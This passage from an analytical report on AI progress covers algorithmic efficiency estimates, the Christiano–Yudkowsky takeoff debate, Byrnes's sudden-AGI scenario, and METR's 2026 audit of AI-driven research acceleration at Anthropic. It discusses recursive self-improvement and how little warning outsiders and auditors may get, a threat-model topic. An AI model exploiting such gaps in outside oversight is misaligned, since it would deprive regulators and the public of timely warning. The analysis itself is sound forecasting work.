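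By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, these gains compounded to about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. In a fuller breakdown, compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in predicting text.

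In their later work on the capability index, Ho and colleagues used a more direct approach. Meta had released three families of Llama models, each with several sizes trained on the same recipe. Within a family, differences in ability mostly show the effect of compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Leading models gained a further 0.297 units a year that compute didn't explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

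e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold gain, the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

By the same numbers, if compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of ability a year, and better methods add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year that record-setting models actually gained. Better methods would therefore account for about half of a trend that looks like the steady result of scaling, so the trend's smoothness isn't evidence that scale alone produced it.

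### Inventions that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the worse version needed to perform as well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

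Combining these improvements with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the networks that had previously led language modelling, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for techniques the experiments hadn't covered, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

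They found much of it by comparing the networks at different scales. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating this widening gap to the compute budgets of 2023 gives:

| Change in method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
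| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. These figures are long extrapolations, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them. But if the result is roughly right, progress in methods has been much lumpier than the smooth trend suggests. A single invention can keep producing gains for years, because its advantage grows as developers train larger models.

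The apparent speed of algorithmic progress therefore also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who have stopped inventing and train the same improved kind of transformer with more compute each year. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% figure would be predicting further inventions from developers who had stopped making them.

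Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably compare each method with one from a few months earlier, which avoids most of the problem. That seems plausible, but the companies haven't published the comparisons.

Other advances in method are counted as growth in compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better model designs gave only a 3.7-fold gain. They argue that the design work was useful mainly for making larger training runs possible, since long runs on many chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about hardware. If a company moves to more and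 faster chips while using the same share of their theoretical speed, its measured progress in methods is zero, even though its engineers may have worked hard to keep that share from falling.

### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10^26 operations, a level that the largest training runs had probably passed in 2025. The strongest models may be exceptions, however. A LessWrong user replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more.

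Kaplan's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that compute produced 60% to 95% of the improvement, because that finding covers an earlier period and only pre-training loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, whose effects a study of pre-training loss can't measure.

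Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It matters most for methods that help only at scale, since researchers need large training runs to discover their full value.

### The transformer from 2017 to ChatGPT

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text. During training, it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas an LSTM processes them in order. The transformer therefore makes much better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. A later study found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system at translating English into French with 61 times less compute.

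A translation specialist could therefore have seen in 2017 that the transformer was important for translation, but there was much less reason to connect it with AGI. Small tests could even have made it look less promising than older designs, which can be more efficient at small scale.

In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT provided evidence that transformers were useful more generally. Both learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then did well on many language tasks after a little extra training. By 2020, an informed observer had two more reasons to take transformers seriously as a route to general AI. Scaling laws showed that their loss fell steadily as compute increased over a huge range, and GPT-3 could attempt new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Most of the public noticed this progress only when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

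A well-informed forecaster could have recognized the transformer's broad importance one to three years after publication, and two to four years before the public did. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, because many other papers from 2017 also reported impressive results but had no lasting influence.

Even the transformer's effect is hard to see in the long-run data. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute (interval 3 to 46), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for 2017 is higher, at 77-fold, or about four years of progress. Ho and colleagues also tested several dates for a change in the rate of progress. They found a pronounced speed-up only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic acceleration.

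### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps in the history of technology, which it called discontinuities. It measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of progress, and a large one equals at least 100.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many of these didn't clearly break from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly caused large jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid and the first nuclear weapons, and five that caused moderate ones. The pyramid and nuclear weapons are very different kinds of jump, since a ruler can break the record for building height by paying for a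 much bigger building, while nuclear weapons depended on new physics.

AI Impacts (2019) followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and deliberately looked for technologies that seemed discontinuous, so it expected its sample to contain too many large jumps. The sample therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of all technologies see one. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this bias using a separate set of 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have had a big jump, and the post guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%, which it says may still be too high. If the 8% is spread over a century, the chance in any one decade is less than 1%.

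But this low rate is a poor guide to AI because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress at the field's existing pace, so an invention in a faster-moving field has to achieve more to count as a ten-year jump. If efficiency doubles every eight months, ten years contain 15 doublings, so a new training method would have to improve efficiency about 33,000-fold. A sudden thousandfold gain would transform AI but count as less than seven years of progress. The rarity of large jumps is therefore weak evidence against a new method that brings AGI much closer.

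### How long until the next one

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI might come soon even if it needs something as new as the transformer or deep learning. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models as neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), transformers (2017), chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024).

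He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. One version assumes that we are looking at a paradigm (a dominant approach) at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life already over is equally likely to be any fraction. If it has lasted T years, it will last more than t further years only when that share is below T/(T + t). So:

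chance of waiting more than t years = T/(T + t)

This chance is three quarters when t = T/3, which leaves a quarter of the probability for an earlier arrival. The transformer was nine years old in 2026 and deep learning was 16:

| Chance that the next advance has arrived | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
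| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives only the first two rows. The others follow from the same formula, and someone who expects AGI next century could quote them just as fairly. But Alexander has reason to expect shorter waits, because AI research now has far more people and will increasingly have help from AI.

The answer depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable, so the date the formula gives mostly reflects an opinion about how hard the missing idea is. If step-by-step reasoning counts, T is two years and the 25% point is only eight months away. If the missing idea is as fundamental as the networks of 1967, the 25% point is about 20 years away. One could also count from when the unsolved problem was described instead of from the last success. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, 37 years ago, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a solution within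 about 12 years.

A simple count gives slightly lower chances than Alexander's. His list has four advances at least as big as the transformer in about 70 years. At that average rate, the chance of another within three years is 16%. The list has three advances at least as big as deep learning, which gives a 19% chance of another on that scale within five years. Both estimates may be too low for today, since few people worked on AI for much of that period. His basic point still holds, because even a 16% chance is far too high to ignore.

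A bigger weakness is that an advance as large as the transformer might not be the one AGI needs. It could make video generation far cheaper but leave continual learning unsolved. If only half of such advances would be enough, a 25% chance of one gives about a 12% chance of AGI by that route. AGI might also need two advances. At a rate of four in 70 years, the chance of at least two within nine years is only 9%, compared with 40% for at least one. Alexander's opponents would point out that none of the six advances on his list has been enough by itself.

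He also expects little delay between the next invention and its full use. He argues that most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies already have the computers. That is a good reason to expect a shorter delay, but companies would still have to learn how to scale the new method. This took years for transformers, and the standard advice on model size was wrong until 2022.

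### Whether new methods continue the old trend

Finally, Alexander claims that if language models stop improving, a new paradigm will probably take over where they left off, "going at the same rate". If he is right, forecasters can extrapolate the trend without knowing which method will sustain it.

The transformer roughly fits this claim, but reasoning models don't, because progress on Epoch AI's index sped up when they arrived. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models account for most of that change in 2024, while Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold only in late 2025. He suggests that both changes may come from the same advance in reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, a new method roughly doubled the rate of progress at each company.

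Pre-training loss has also begun to fall faster than its earlier trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. If fivefold yearly growth in compute had produced the earlier decline, compute would have to grow about 78,000-fold (5^7) a year to produce the later one under the same scaling law. No company can buy that much, so better methods or data probably explain most of the change. Some of the improvement could be specific to code, since training on more code would lower the loss on this sample.

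These cases suggest that a new method can make progress faster than the old trend implies. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if language models stopped improving, because in each case the existing approach was still improving when the new method arrived. On Alexander's own list, modern deep learning came 43 years after the networks of 1967. He expects only a few months of confusion this time, while companies try the ideas they already have. But if the right idea works well only at large scale, it may look unremarkable in small tests, and companies might have to pay for many large training runs before they find it.

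## Whether a breakthrough would arrive gradually and be noticed

Nobody can predict when a missing idea will be discovered, but its early results might give some warning. How much warning depends on whether progress is smooth, whether it is slow enough for anyone to respond, and whether people outside the company developing it can see it. People arguing about "sudden" AGI often treat these as one question.

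Progress toward AGI can be smooth and still be too fast to prepare for. If a system has to improve tenfold between the first clear sign of promise and AGI, its performance has to double about 3.3 times. That leaves more than three years to prepare if performance doubles every year, but less than seven weeks if it doubles every two weeks. A company that keeps its progress secret can also surprise everyone else, even if that progress is slow and smooth.

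### A worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the best-known case for gradual arrival in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very useful, so people would adopt it and competitors would copy it, and the transformative system would then replace something nearly as good.

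Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He called this a "slow" takeoff, though it would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

If he is right, the signs will be hard to miss, because companies will sell successively better products, and revenue and investment will climb well before AI transforms the economy. Language models have followed the early part of this pattern.

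The argument for gradual arrival is weakest for technologies that are useless until they are finished, such as a bridge, which is no use if it crosses only 90% of a river. With most technologies, though, the first version that works usually works badly. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and aeroplanes took years to become useful for much. People who expect general AI to arrive suddenly have to explain why it would be useless until it was nearly complete.

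### Insights that cross a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano at length in 2021, thinks a few key insights could matter far more than all the small steps around them. One of his examples is human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet humans have traveled to the moon while chimpanzees have made no progress toward spaceflight.

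Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so there was no pressure for weaker forms of those abilities to appear first. But AI developers aim for usefulness the whole time, so they should find the weaker forms early. This argument applies well to companies that sell chatbots but less well to a small group trying to build a general learning algorithm, since the group may not care whether its early versions are useful.

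Yudkowsky also uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, and k is below one, a single fission leads to a limited total:

total fissions = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is above one, the total has no limit and the reaction grows by itself. Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to AI that improves AI. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more of similar size, the process eventually dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps going.

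Fermi's team, however, worked out in advance which layer of graphite and uranium would start a self-sustaining reaction. They knew from theory what to measure, and they measured the neutrons as they added each layer. AI researchers have no such theory, though the effect of AI on the speed of AI research is probably the closest equivalent to k, the reactor's neutron multiplication factor, that anyone can estimate. Benchmark scores might give little warning before the threshold, because several insights could each have little effect until someone combined them.

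Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction to disagree about. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence. A Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard the year before, one point short of gold, so a worse version did come first.

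### A new kind of AI with no useful early version

Of the three predictions, Steven Byrnes's implies the least warning. He predicts that AGI will come from a brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He thinks language models were useful early because they imitate text by people who already knew a great deal. A system that had to work everything out for itself would do almost nothing impressive until its learning algorithm worked properly, and then it could keep learning past the human level.

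Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is three years for a team of ten, or six months for a team of 60 if they can divide the work. He also expects the system to need little compute by today's standards, so companies that already own large data centres could run many copies at once.

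Before a breakthrough, an observer might see papers on small systems that learn simple tasks from unusually little experience. Revenue, time horizons and capability indices would give no sign of it, because they would still reflect progress in language models. METR's time horizons, for example, could keep doubling on schedule until the breakthrough made them irrelevant.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program is a small example of what Byrnes has in mind. In 2017 it started from random moves and overtook one of the strongest chess programs after about four hours of training. But AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips, and chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. DeepMind had also published closely related Go programs in the previous two years, so specialists had some warning.

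Two other objections to Byrnes are stronger. First, new methods, including transformers, have usually needed years of adjustment before they worked at scale, and Byrnes has to assume that the algorithm he predicts won't. Second, developers would have good reason to train the new system on human text or connect it to a language model, which would make even early versions useful. Byrnes could reply that a company might do this within weeks of getting the algorithm to work. His case depends mostly on whether a fairly simple algorithm exists, which nobody can show without finding it.

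The rarity of large jumps in past technologies slightly favours Christiano's view, and emergent abilities show that a score can stay flat while a model steadily improves. Both are weak evidence about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. It is easier to check how much warning people have had of changes in existing AI.

### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which is equivalent to roughly five months of progress at the earlier rate.

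Mythos Preview's position above the old trend line could have been the start of a faster trend or the result of a single good model. Anthropic's estimate of the new slope depended on where the change began. Growth had risen 1.86-fold if the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it started one model later, with Opus 4.6. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which lay near the old line. That looked like evidence for a single good model, but Opus 4.7 was reportedly smaller than Mythos Preview, so it wasn't a fair test.

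Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. Outsiders learned of the jump only when Anthropic announced it, and because the company said it couldn't publish the details, they had to take its word for the cause.

By autumn the faster trend was clearer, but mainly to people who could see unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support a story in which progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models rule that story out. Adding the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

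Even with good data, a change in the pace of progress takes months to detect. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models rises about 14 points a year, and its 90% range for mid-November 2026 extended 6 points above the central forecast. If the pace suddenly doubled, new models' lead over the trend line would grow by about 1.2 points a month. It would take five months for a typical record-setting model to score above the range, and by then developers would have made ten months' worth of progress at the old rate.

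### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside attempt to measure a speed-up while it was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

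METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

With every developer's models included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's later speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide. The comparison also depends on a point on the index representing the same improvement across the scale, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

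METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI's share, so AI is multiplying progress by about 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues also calculated. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, which fits what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview.

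These estimates don't mean that AI runs the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish only a table describing what it had seen and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz suspects that the full case is stronger than the published one.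 But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to read it.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this makes the estimate wrong, but the best evidence on the question is one organisation's judgement of one company.

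### How late the public found out

Anthropic's risk reports on its models were a poor source of warning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report, which argued that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with loosely worded questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

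The private version of the August report revealed more than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. According to the public version, AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

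Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

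At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. If the July models did meet the threshold, the public learned of it after a delay of almost four months, which at double speed would have brought nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

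Many specialists were surprised too, even though some of the warning was public. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Google DeepMind's different account

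In October 2026, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that month that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

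Senior people at Google described the situation differently that month. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Business Insider, said co-founder Sergey Brin had described AI development at the company as accelerating, with its models beginning to help build their successors. He said Google would be several models further on by the time people saw the video about Argon's launch. Vihan Jain, who leads self-improvement work for Gemini, wrote that post-training teams used to ask for chips but now asked for access to Argon. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

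These accounts can all be true. If the remaining problems are getting harder, AI may do a large share of the research without making progress faster than before. AI would still be a major factor, because progress would have slowed without it. There might also be a modest speed-up that is too small to show on the index after a few months. Or Google's pace may have changed between October and late November, since Anthropic's seems to have changed quickly.

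The audiences also differed. A safety report has to support a decision about risk, while executives talking about a new product have reason to sound excited. I would give the report more weight if I were choosing only between those two, but METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show which description of Google is right.

### Which signs would come before the change

A useful warning sign has to appear early, and somebody outside the company has to be able to see it. Most candidates fail on one count or the other:

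| Sign | When it would appear | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| A new method learns from far less data in small experiments | Before the change | Specialists, if the researchers publish |
| AI makes important research contributions without help | Before progress speeds up further | The company and its auditors |
| Unreleased models score above the trend | As the change begins | The company and its auditors |
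| Released models score above the trend | Months later | Anyone |
| AI companies' revenue grows faster | After customers adopt the models | Anyone |

AI company staff's estimates of how much AI helps them should be an early sign of a breakthrough, since people notice a better tool before it produces a better model, but these estimates are unreliable. The LessWrong user wunan quoted a post in which a critic noted that the Anthropic staff who used AI most had reported a median twofold gain, and a mean of more than threefold, while all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. But wunan didn't believe the gains, because the developers in METR's early trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

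How much such a gain would speed up overall progress is also unclear. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, from which the company concluded that overall progress had sped up less than twofold and that a twofold speedup would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Greenblatt calculated that a fourfold gain would already speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

The amount of code has a similar problem. Kwa shows that the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output fits two different situations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers now spend most of their time on other bottlenecks. Or the speed-up in coding may be much smaller, and the extra code is more valuable to the research. The share of code that AI writes is even less informative, because it can't go above 100%. AI already wrote most of Google's production code when the company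 reported no significant acceleration.

Revenue is public and hard to fake, but the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth speeds up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

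Revenue growth would still be a good early sign of the economic transformation Christiano describes. But it would come too late to warn of a new ability that a company uses only for its own research, and it would give no warning of Byrnes's scenario.

Public contests avoid the problem of secrecy because anyone can follow them. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, into those by people and those by AI agents. A sudden run of records by AI would be a clear sign of a breakthrough. A lack of such records would be weaker evidence that there hasn't been one, because a company with a much better training method has good reason not to enter.

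The earliest sign of a new kind of AI would probably be a small experiment in which a system learns an unfamiliar task with about as little practice as a person needs. Researchers could test for this now, without waiting for a large model. But many promising small results come to nothing, so a forecaster who reacted to each one would raise many false alarms. Researchers who made a breakthrough might also stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and correctly inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. The same inference is harder in AI because the leading companies already keep most of their methods secret.

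Auditors are therefore the outsiders best placed to see a change early, but their access depends on the company. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached any conclusion.
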